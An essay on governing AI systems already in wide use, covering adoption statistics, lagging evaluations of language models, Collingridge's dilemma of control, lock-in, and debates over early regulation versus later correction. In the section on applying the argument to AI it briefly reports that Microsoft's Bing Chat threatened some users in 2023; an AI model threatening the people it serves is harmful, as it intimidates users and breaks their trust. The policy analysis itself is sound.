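# Governing AI after adoption has outrun the evidence needed to assess it

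## Why AI is in use before its effects are known

Governing AI after adoption means deciding whether to keep an artificial intelligence system that people already rely on, restrict it, renegotiate its terms or stop using it. These decisions tend to come late. A hospital can give its staff a chatbot within weeks, but a study of its effects on patients takes a year or two, and by then the staff, the budget and the other software have adjusted to the tool. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Large language models, the programs trained on very large amounts of text that run ChatGPT and similar products, make the problem harder because they have spread faster than earlier technologies and their makers replace them every few months.

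### How widely people use AI, and what researchers know about its effects

About 53% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) within three years of its first mass-market product, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The personal computer and the internet both spread more slowly. A Microsoft measure in the same report puts US use lower, at 28.3% in late 2025.

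Counts of firms diverge even more. In a McKinsey survey reported by Stanford HAI, 88% of respondents worldwide said in 2025 that their organisation used AI in at least one business function. The US figure was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Much of the gap arises because the Census Bureau also samples small firms, which use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers report higher use than these Census Bureau figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites about 41% of individuals using generative AI for their work in November 2025. Much of this use was shallow. In nearly every business function, fewer than one organisation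 in ten had scaled up AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

US federal agencies must file an inventory of their AI uses. For 2025, 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The doubling overstates the change in practice. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 entries that had reached a pilot or full service. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the rise probably reflected better reporting as well as new uses, along with a jump at NASA to 425 entries. Many of the listed uses directly affect people. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 170 at the Department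 of Justice that support law enforcement and 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs in health and medical services.

Researchers know much more about how AI affects single tasks than about how it affects firms or economies. Stanford HAI collects studies in which customer-support agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, and software developers completed 26% more proposed code changes. It calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed". Among the studies it lists, Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% across 12,000 European firms, while Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 executives in four countries, who reported widespread use but minimal gains so far.

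Research on language models in healthcare is extensive, but little of it provides strong evidence. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 of them, or 2.5%, used a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 were randomised trials. Clinical agents were the fastest-growing topic, but only seven of its 678 records were such studies.

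### What an evaluation needs

The effect of an AI system is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened to the same people over the same period without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so evaluators have to estimate it. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the system. A before-and-after comparison uses the earlier outcome as the estimate. The change it measures therefore combines the effect of the system with that of everything else that changed in the meantime, and the two cannot be separated using the figures alone.

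AI's contribution to American productivity is hard to isolate. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade, and Stanford HAI reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2026) reads this as a possible early sign of AI's contribution. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) estimates that AI added only 0.01 percentage points to growth in total factor productivity, a related measure. AI's effect on employment is also hard to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) compared occupations within the same firms and found that jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 16% in the most AI-exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. This design is much better than a before-and-after comparison, but Frank and colleagues (2026) found that conditions in exposed occupations had begun to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

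An evaluation also needs enough time for effects to appear. A change in speed shows up within days, but a loss of skill may take years to appear. The product must also stay the same, because a result helps a buyer only if researchers tested the version on sale. A drug's molecule does not change between the trial and the pharmacy, but the supplier of a language model can change the model without changing the product's name.

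### How AI strains all of these at once

Heavy use of AI makes it hard to recruit people who will work without it for comparison. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had this problem in its trials with software developers (METR, 2026). In the first, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers proposed their own tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers (ten of them from the first) and more than 800 tasks. This time more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

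The sample therefore lacked the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. The raw results pointed to time savings of 18% among returning developers and 4% among new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR judged the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which likely put some people off, so attachment to AI does not explain the whole loss of participants.

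Surgeons and their evaluators faced the same obstacle long before AI. Laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through keyhole incisions, spread quickly, and *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis* recounts that randomised trials came late, after much of the profession had made up its mind. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* (health technology assessment, the study of whether treatments and devices are worth adopting) describes early adoption as a "research killer". Once a technology is in clinical use, interest in paying for more evidence fades, and randomly assigning patients becomes harder to defend.

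AI models may also be replaced before trials of them are published. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a new model family supersedes the last every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. If a supplier released model A in January 2025 and a successor every nine months, a hospital trial of model A that began design in April 2025 and took 18 months would be published in October 2026, after two successors had been released.

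| Date | The trial | The supplier's models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Model A comes out |
| April 2025 | Researchers choose model A and start the design | A is the newest |
| October 2025 | Patients are enrolling | Model B succeeds A |
| July 2026 | The manuscript is with a journal | Model C succeeds B |
| October 2026 | The results on model A appear | A is 21 months old and two versions behind |

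If a new version came out every six months, model A would be three versions behind. That is close to typical. The median randomised trial in the medical collection tested a model released 21 months before publication, and by a second measure randomised trials were about 2.8 generations behind the newest models.

The lag between a model's release and the publication of studies on it is growing, at least in medicine. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026. Part of this increase is mechanical, since a model that gets no new versions ages by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept to the mix of models they were studying in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset 56% of the growth that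 would otherwise have occurred.

Most of the delay in publishing evaluations of language models occurs before a journal receives the manuscript. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluate language models and found that the newest model in each was a median of 474 days old. For the 545 journal articles with usable dates, a median of 299 days passed between the model's release and the journal's receipt of the manuscript, and a further 137 between receipt and publication. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor's release. Of all the journal articles published after a successor's release, four in five had also reached the journal after it, so faster peer review would remove only some of the delay. The evidence for the year-to-year trend is weaker than the evidence for the lag itself,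 because most of the 2023 and 2024 papers came from existing reviews, while nearly all the 2026 papers came from new searches.

Researchers could avoid some of the lag. In the medical collection, 62% of randomised trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions. Among studies of families still in development, randomised trials lagged no further than other designs. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the length of the trial, and suggest that trials use the newest model at registration or treat the model as a replaceable part. That conclusion rests on 22 trials. It also rests on a comparison with other kinds of study, which also lag, so it does not show that a well-chosen model would still be current when the results arrive.

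*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, argues that a 500-day-old study can remain authoritative about the system it tested, and that the problem arises when its conclusion is worded as a claim about AI now. Many studies do this. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts it audited draw conclusions about "AI" as a category, and that only 18.4% of the full papers give the date of testing. Half of the medical randomised trials that name a model family do not give enough detail to identify the version. Researchers often cannot solve the problem by repeating the test, because suppliers retire old models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), which matches retirement dates to 5,242 papers, exempts only models with openly published weights from this risk, since anyone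 can keep a copy of those.

### The dilemma of control and Buxton's rule

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out Collingridge's two conditions for avoiding the harms of a technology. Somebody must know that the technology does harm or will do so, and it must still be possible to change it. The two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, Collingridge wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of the car, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time Collingridge was writing, everyone could see the damage, but the car was very hard to change because of entrenchment,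 in which other systems, habits and interests adjust to a technology until changing it is slow and costly.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the argument around it. Collingridge used it to introduce his argument for decisions that are easy to reverse. Croy objects that the dilemma allows only for ignorance or for knowledge that comes too late, when most technologies lie somewhere between. Nobody in 1908 could predict the consequences of the car, but in 1990 people could forecast a good deal about the electric car. Croy's objection applies to AI to some extent. A hospital can expect a chatbot to give false answers sometimes, even if it cannot predict how often, or whether doctors will notice.

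The health economist Martin Buxton stated a similar idea as a rule about evaluation: "It is always too early, until suddenly, it is too late". *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* explains that assessors who wait for enough patients may keep a useful treatment from the public, while those who start early have little to assess. Assessors who work for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on what to fund, still use the rule. In *NICE's early value assessment* they report that there is no evidence if they start too soon, and there may be more competing products than the assessment can cover if they start too late.

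Collingridge and Buxton disagree, in effect, about whether waiting brings knowledge. In Collingridge's dilemma of control it does, but by then the knowledge is expensive to act on. Buxton's "too late" can also mean that a fair comparison is no longer possible. METR's second trial looks more like Buxton's case. A buyer who waits for evidence about AI may find the system expensive to give up and still have no good estimate of what it does.

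### Three kinds of lock-in

Entrenchment can end in lock-in, where users stay with a system or supplier even if a better option exists, because the switching cost (everything they must spend or lose to replace it) exceeds the cost of staying. With AI, the term "lock-in" covers three situations, each with a different switching cost.

An organisation becomes locked in to a supplier when its contract, security approvals, staff accounts and stored data are all tied to that company. It can then adopt the supplier's next model easily, but switching to a competitor's takes substantial work.

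An organization can become locked in to a single model or application. A hospital that has tested a model on its own records, written instructions for it and taught staff to catch its typical errors must repeat much of that work for any replacement, even one from the same supplier. If the supplier retires the model, the hospital has to do this work without having chosen to switch.

An organisation is locked in to using AI for a task when it could change supplier and system but could not go back to doing the work unaided. It may have cut posts, stopped training people or taken on more work than its staff can handle alone. The nearest evidence comes from METR's developers, who were reluctant to work without AI but far from unable to. Stanford HAI describes a study that asked American users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. In early 2026 the average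 was $125 and the median $11.40, so a typical user would give up the tools for little money, while a minority would want much more. The study covers consumers, and a high figure may show only that they find the tools useful.

Competition between suppliers helps with dependence on a single supplier, because an overseer worried about prices can seek rival bids. It does little to reduce dependence on AI itself. If an overseer comes to doubt that AI suits the task, there need to be people who can still do it without AI.

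Large public IT programmes are a useful comparison because governments have faced this problem with them for decades and auditors have recorded what happened. Ministries bought payroll, tax and health-record systems on multi-year contracts, came to depend on them before anyone had measured the results, and then had to choose whether to pay, renegotiate or withdraw. A payroll system stays in service largely unchanged for years, but a language model lasts months, so AI buyers can reconsider often but seldom have a settled product to audit. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen steeply, which makes a long fixed-price contract a worse bargain. AI buyers also have more suppliers to choose from. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that medical researchers named 5 distinct model families in the first quarter of 2023 and 37 in the second quarter of 2026, while the share of the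 most-named family fell from 72% to 25%. These differences should make it easier to leave an AI supplier than to leave the builder of a tax system. The IT record is less useful on giving up AI for a task altogether, since a government that scrapped a failed payroll system normally bought another.

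## The case for acting before a technology is entrenched

One answer to the dilemma of control is to act early and accept that some early decisions will be wrong. People who take this view agree that knowledge improves with time, but they argue that the power to act on it shrinks faster, so a rough decision made before a technology spreads can do more good than a well-informed one made afterwards.

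The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) made an influential version of this argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. He wrote that a society has the widest choice when a machine or system is first introduced. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the choices in place, until "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes". Winner compared new technologies to laws, because people may live under either for generations, and he wanted the public to debate them with the same care.

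### From first users to organised defenders

Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester shows how choices become fixed. Researchers at the University of California worked on the machine from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in one pass, whereas crews of pickers had gone through each field three or four times. At first, only the growers who bought a harvester depended on it, and they could have gone back to hiring crews if it had failed.

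Plant breeders then adjusted to the mechanical harvester by developing tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive its rough handling. A harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved five to seven dollars a ton, so a grower saving six dollars a ton had to harvest more than 8,000 tons to recover the price, which only large farms could do. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the total harvest grew. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Going back to hand-picking would have meant re-creating farms and crews that no longer existed.

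By this stage the harvester had defenders. A few hundred large growers can organise more easily than thousands of former pickers who have moved on to other work. Lawyers for a group of farm workers sued the university for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting the charge "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". Winner noticed that opponents of such machines began to look like opponents of progress. None of this required a plot, and two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the machine's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry.

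Interests can also shape a technology before anyone uses it. Winner traced the harvester to decades of research at public agricultural colleges that had favoured large farming companies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found a similar imbalance early in the US debate on AI, in six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They told legislators what AI would do, and used that account to present some kinds of regulation as unworkable or even anti-American. A legislature that acts early has fewer dependent users to worry about, but it may still hear mostly from the companies selling the technology.

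### Harms that withdrawal does not repair

Early action matters most when removing the technology would not undo the damage. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory, for an estimated $500,000, while he was fighting the skilled moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then, Winner writes, the machines had destroyed the union, and abandoning them did not bring it back.

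*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defends AI regulation with the example of thalidomide, a drug that left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities. The United States escaped most of the harm because its drug regulator had not approved thalidomide for sale.

A good safety record is weak evidence against the risk of rare disasters. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the disaster on its tenth in 1986. If every launch had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, the chance of nine safe launches in a row would have been about 39%.

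### Institutions for looking ahead

Technology assessment, the study of how a new technology is likely to affect society, began in the United States in the 1960s with subjects such as supersonic aircraft, pollution and genetic screening. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to conduct these studies for its members, and stopped funding it in 1995. The office could inform a decision but had no power to delay a product. Several European parliaments have similar bodies.

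Good advice about a technology can still come too late to affect the important choices. Stirling (2014), in *Towards Innovation Democracy?*, complains that official scrutiny is usually limited to whether particular risks are tolerable, often "at a time too late for significant change". He wants governments to ask earlier which of several possible directions an industry should take. Dutch researchers had tried to address the same problem through constructive technology assessment, which brings users and other affected people into the design work while engineers can still change the product. Winner shows why design matters by citing the historian David Noble, who compared two kinds of automated machine tool with similar components and found that the choice between them affected how much power managers and workers had on the shop floor.

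Responsible innovation extends the idea from design to the whole conduct of research. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) divides it into four parts. Anticipation means asking early what effects a technology could have and how uncertain they are. Inclusion means giving people outside the project a say. Reflexivity means that innovators examine their own assumptions and the limits of what they know. Responsiveness is the ability to change course as a result.

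Entrenchment threatens responsiveness in particular. A hospital could consult its patients about an AI system, list the likely harms and question its own motives, and still be unable to change anything if its contract and staffing already depended on the system. Stilgoe and his co-authors developed the framework partly through a publicly funded British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Nobody relied on that technology yet, so stopping or redirecting the work was much easier than it would be with a product in daily use.

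### Applying the argument to AI

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding evidence before regulating can keep that evidence from appearing. They were answering people such as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and said regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Companies control much of that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, so a model's openly offensive statements get more attention than its subtler biases.

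Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for proof to gain time. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that an industry can misuse such demands, but it doesn't settle whether a particular demand about AI is reasonable. Researchers had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, while some of the AI harms in dispute have never occurred.

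Casper and colleagues' argument for acting early is strongest for rules that produce information. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with a system, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list fifteen measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Mandatory records matter because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, in case an opponent in court finds them.

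Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the two kinds of rule are considered separately. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. The remaining dispute is whether registration and reporting commit a government to much. Critics fear that these requirements would burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the large developers have already promised to do the most burdensome of these things, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded legislators. They assert that the burden is low but do not measure it. The requirements would also produce mainly developers' tests and records of failures, which cannot replace a comparison with people who work without the system.

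Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a different argument, based on how harms spread. They treat AI as a complex system, one whose many parts interact so that a small failure can cascade. In such systems, they write, the case for robust intervention "may decline over time", because the intervention stops working. They compare this to a pandemic. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 cases and doubles every three days, and health workers can isolate 500 people. After nine days there are 80 cases and isolation can stop it. After thirty days there are more than 10,000, and although officials know far more about the disease, isolation can no longer contain it.

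The argument applies to AI harms that spread from one system to another, such as a flaw in an automated trading tool that many firms use. It is weaker for a chatbot that gives one hospital bad advice, because the harm stays within that hospital, which can still switch the chatbot off. Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks where a system has few connections to others. They also want early rules to be easy to revise as knowledge grows.

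Some US legislators now propose requiring approval before release, the strictest form of early control. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require it for advanced AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Two other proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Requiring approval goes further than Casper and colleagues argue for, because a refusal keeps a product off the market. Its supporters need to argue that the harm could be irreversible or spread fast.

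The European Union legislated earlier, and Eguiluz and colleagues present its AI Act as an answer to the dilemma of control. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses and gives developers supervised environments to test products in. It came into force in August 2024, but its main requirements for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, under the amended timetable described in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026). Hospitals, employers and schools can come to depend on many systems before then.

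### Early warnings and false alarms

The most extensive collection of evidence for early action is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume has 14 case studies in which authorities failed to act on a warning. The editors asked contributors to judge each decision by the standards of its time. The losses ranged from hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to the collapse of fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second volume added cases including lead in petrol, mercury and the insecticide DDT.

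These cases show how much harm ignoring a warning can do, but not how often warnings prove right, because the editors chose cases in which the danger was real. In preparing the first volume, they asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation or needless scares. A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose it. Four cases qualified, all from the United States.

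| Alarm | What the authorities did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Planned for extra corn planting | The blight returned but did much less damage |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population | No epidemic came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a cancer warning on the label | The mechanism that causes cancer in rats appears not to matter in humans |
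| Food irradiation, from 1968 | Withdrew one approval and gave no new ones until the 1980s | Reviews found the food safe for consumers |

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. The science was still unsettled in another third, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on how one treats those cases. If all of them, roughly 29, proved harmless, there would be about 33 false alarms, more than a third of the total.

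The method has other weaknesses. Hansen and two co-authors had published the count earlier, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that their criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. A commentary from Cambridge Network criticizes the definition for leaving out every scare that did not lead to regulation. One such scare was the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Hansen and Tickner do not count it as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, although fewer British parents vaccinated their children. The 88 cases also come from published complaints, which omit both successful precautions and mistakes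 that nobody complained about. The study is good evidence that critics' lists exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it does not measure the share of precautionary rules that prove unnecessary.

The swine flu case shows how much harm and expense a false alarm can cause. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the strain behind the 1918–19 pandemic, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disorder, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The disorder appeared in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Federal, state and local agencies spent more than $124 million, and lawsuits probably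 cost another $100 million.

Even so, the decision was defensible. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had cost the country about 70,000 lives and $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of that, a roughly 3% chance of a repeat was enough to justify the money. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but others feared that distribution would then take too long.

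### Speculative forecasts and lost benefits

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *If and Then* (2007), criticised the debate over the ethics of nanotechnology for starting from remote possibilities. A writer supposes that a technology might one day transform human beings, and a few sentences later treats the transformation as under way and demanding action now. Nordmann thought that such speculation took attention away from present problems. The swine flu warning rested on an actual outbreak and three separate theories about how influenza recurs, and its failure suggests that even well-founded forecasts can be wrong.

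The best reply is that an uncertain forecast can justify monitoring and reporting duties, while a ban needs a better forecast. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and how that prediction led people to look for it. Nordmann's worry about attention remains, because people who monitor for the wrong harm may miss the one that is happening. For AI systems already in use, his objection is a reason to study their present effects first.

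Critics also object that early limits deprive people of benefits. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", treating the early stage as a reason to regulate less. The lost benefits can be real, as with food irradiation. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that its benefits would exceed its costs by more than two to one, and that irradiating 10% of poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that consumers lost little, because producers could make food safer through better hygiene. A limit does less harm when people have an acceptable substitute. Stirling adds that adoption has hidden losses too, since money and skill that go into one technology are not available for others.

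Eguiluz and colleagues argue that regulation helps innovation, and they point to aviation. In 1959, the chance of a fatal accident on a departure in the United States or Canada was one in 25,000. It has since fallen to about one in 29 million in the United States or the EU. This before-and-after comparison shows that an industry can flourish under strict rules. But engines, navigation and training also improved over those decades, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules, or what the rules delayed.

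### When the early moment has passed

The chance to act early has passed for everyday chatbots, but it may remain for uses that few organisations had scaled up by 2025, such as AI agents. On this view, an overseer should concentrate on those uses and decide on limits before staff and budgets adjust to the technology.

Some choices remain after a technology is adopted. Winner separates the decision to have a technology from later decisions about its design. A company with permission to build a power line must still choose its route and the design of its towers. Engineers later added electronic sorters to the tomato harvester, which changed its effect on wealth and power in Californian farming. Each new AI model gives buyers a chance to ask for changes, but it does not bring back staff who could do the work without AI.

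Overseers can also decide in advance what evidence will make them act. Kolt and colleagues note that prominent AI rules allow for revision without specifying what would prompt it. Liu proposes such triggers for robots that run on general AI models. In a warehouse, robots may take over the carrying while the pickers keep their jobs, so employment figures do not change at first. Regular reports on which tasks the robots do would reveal the change sooner, and agreed thresholds would determine when to intervene.

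The case for acting early is least useful for a system people already depend on, because it implies that strong measures now achieve less and cost more. But late change is possible. American buildings, buses and pavements shut out many disabled people for decades, mostly through neglect, before a movement of disabled people took up the issue in the 1970s. As Winner recounts, the public came to see that justice required a remedy, and designers and builders then remade a wide range of these structures and vehicles.

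## The case for allowing use and correcting harms later

Some writers on risk think the ordinary way to make a technology safe is to let people use it, watch for problems and fix them. They would restrict a new product beforehand only for a special reason. They accept that evidence arrives late, but they expect people to still have enough power to act on it, which Collingridge doubted.

### Learning by trial and error

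The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, or coping with dangers once they appear and recovering from them. He thought anticipation suited dangers that people understood well and could expect to meet, but he preferred resilience for the many dangers that nobody could predict with confidence.

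Suppose a health department can imagine ten ways a new system might fail, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of happening, and can afford to prevent two of them. There is still a 57% chance that at least one of the other eight will happen. Spending the same money on trained staff, backups and a way to report problems would help with any of the ten. But if one failure had a 90% chance and the others 1% each, the department should prevent the likely one.

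Wildavsky also objected to requiring proof that something is safe before anyone tries it. Use produces knowledge and income, and he argued that richer societies are generally safer. He assumed that people usually notice early mistakes and that these are usually small enough to survive.

Adam Thierer turned this preference into a policy rule in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, unless objectors make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. For ordinary problems, he relies on existing remedies such as lawsuits and consumer-protection law, and on people's ability to adapt. He assumes that most harms from new products are repairable, and that the benefits lost to a precautionary rule are easy to overlook because nobody sees the products it prevented. A commentary in the National Law Review applies similar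 reasoning to American states, warning that a rush to copy model AI laws could trap them "in the technological past" and that some backers may want rules that keep smaller competitors out.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of this case for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each step can only happen so fast, so a sudden advance in methods does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

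Electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs during development was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer.

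The case for allowing use and correcting harms later rests on the premise that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that this use deepens slowly enough for institutions to respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that this should hold even if AI's abilities advance quickly. It also acknowledges that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

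Some of the slowness comes from regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices as one limit on high-stakes uses. The delay that makes later correction workable therefore depends partly on earlier rules, and a government that repealed them could not count on that delay.

Resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the word, requires a lot of work before anything goes wrong, including early-warning systems, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and transparency from the developers of high-stakes systems. Casper and colleagues, who argue for acting early, want many of the same things, but the two sides disagree about limits on who may build or release powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for models and bans on releasing their weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. They argue that the knowledge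 is already widespread, and that a defence built on restriction fails all at once if someone leaks a model.

Slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, because attackers can do damage with AI without first reorganising a company. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the argument about jobs but thought that AI's unexpected abilities could justify extraordinary government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point about attackers in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from a new ability than attackers do. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match, and defenders used these tools to make software safer. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the AI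 transition to go smoothly, and name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended.

They also think restricting release would delay wide access by only a few months, since freely available models soon catch up with the best closed ones. A few months can still be useful if defenders use them to repair weaknesses. These proponents acknowledge that the US government has been slow to do its share of that work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. A country could allow wide use because of this argument and never build the defences that were supposed to come with it.

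The argument also leaves room for laws on harms that are already happening, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell.

### What the 2026 data show about slow diffusion

In May 2026, 62% of Americans in a survey tracked by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* said they used generative AI at work or at home. Nearly 90% of these users used it weekly, but only about a quarter used it daily, or roughly 15% of everyone surveyed. Executives surveyed in seven countries between May and July 2026 expected only modest growth in AI adoption. A net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, and in most countries firms expected their use of generative AI to fall.

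People who think AI is spreading unusually fast point to the number of users. Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, calculated that the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons ignore how much people use the technology. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high count of doctors using AI includes many who use it only to transcribe dictated notes.

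The pace of adoption also differs greatly between occupations. AI coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Health AI systems that matched human diagnosis in research often needed another three to five years for approval, integration and training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the lack of a clear effect on whole economies fits slow integration, but also the early part of a "J-curve", in which firms pay to reorganise before their output rises.

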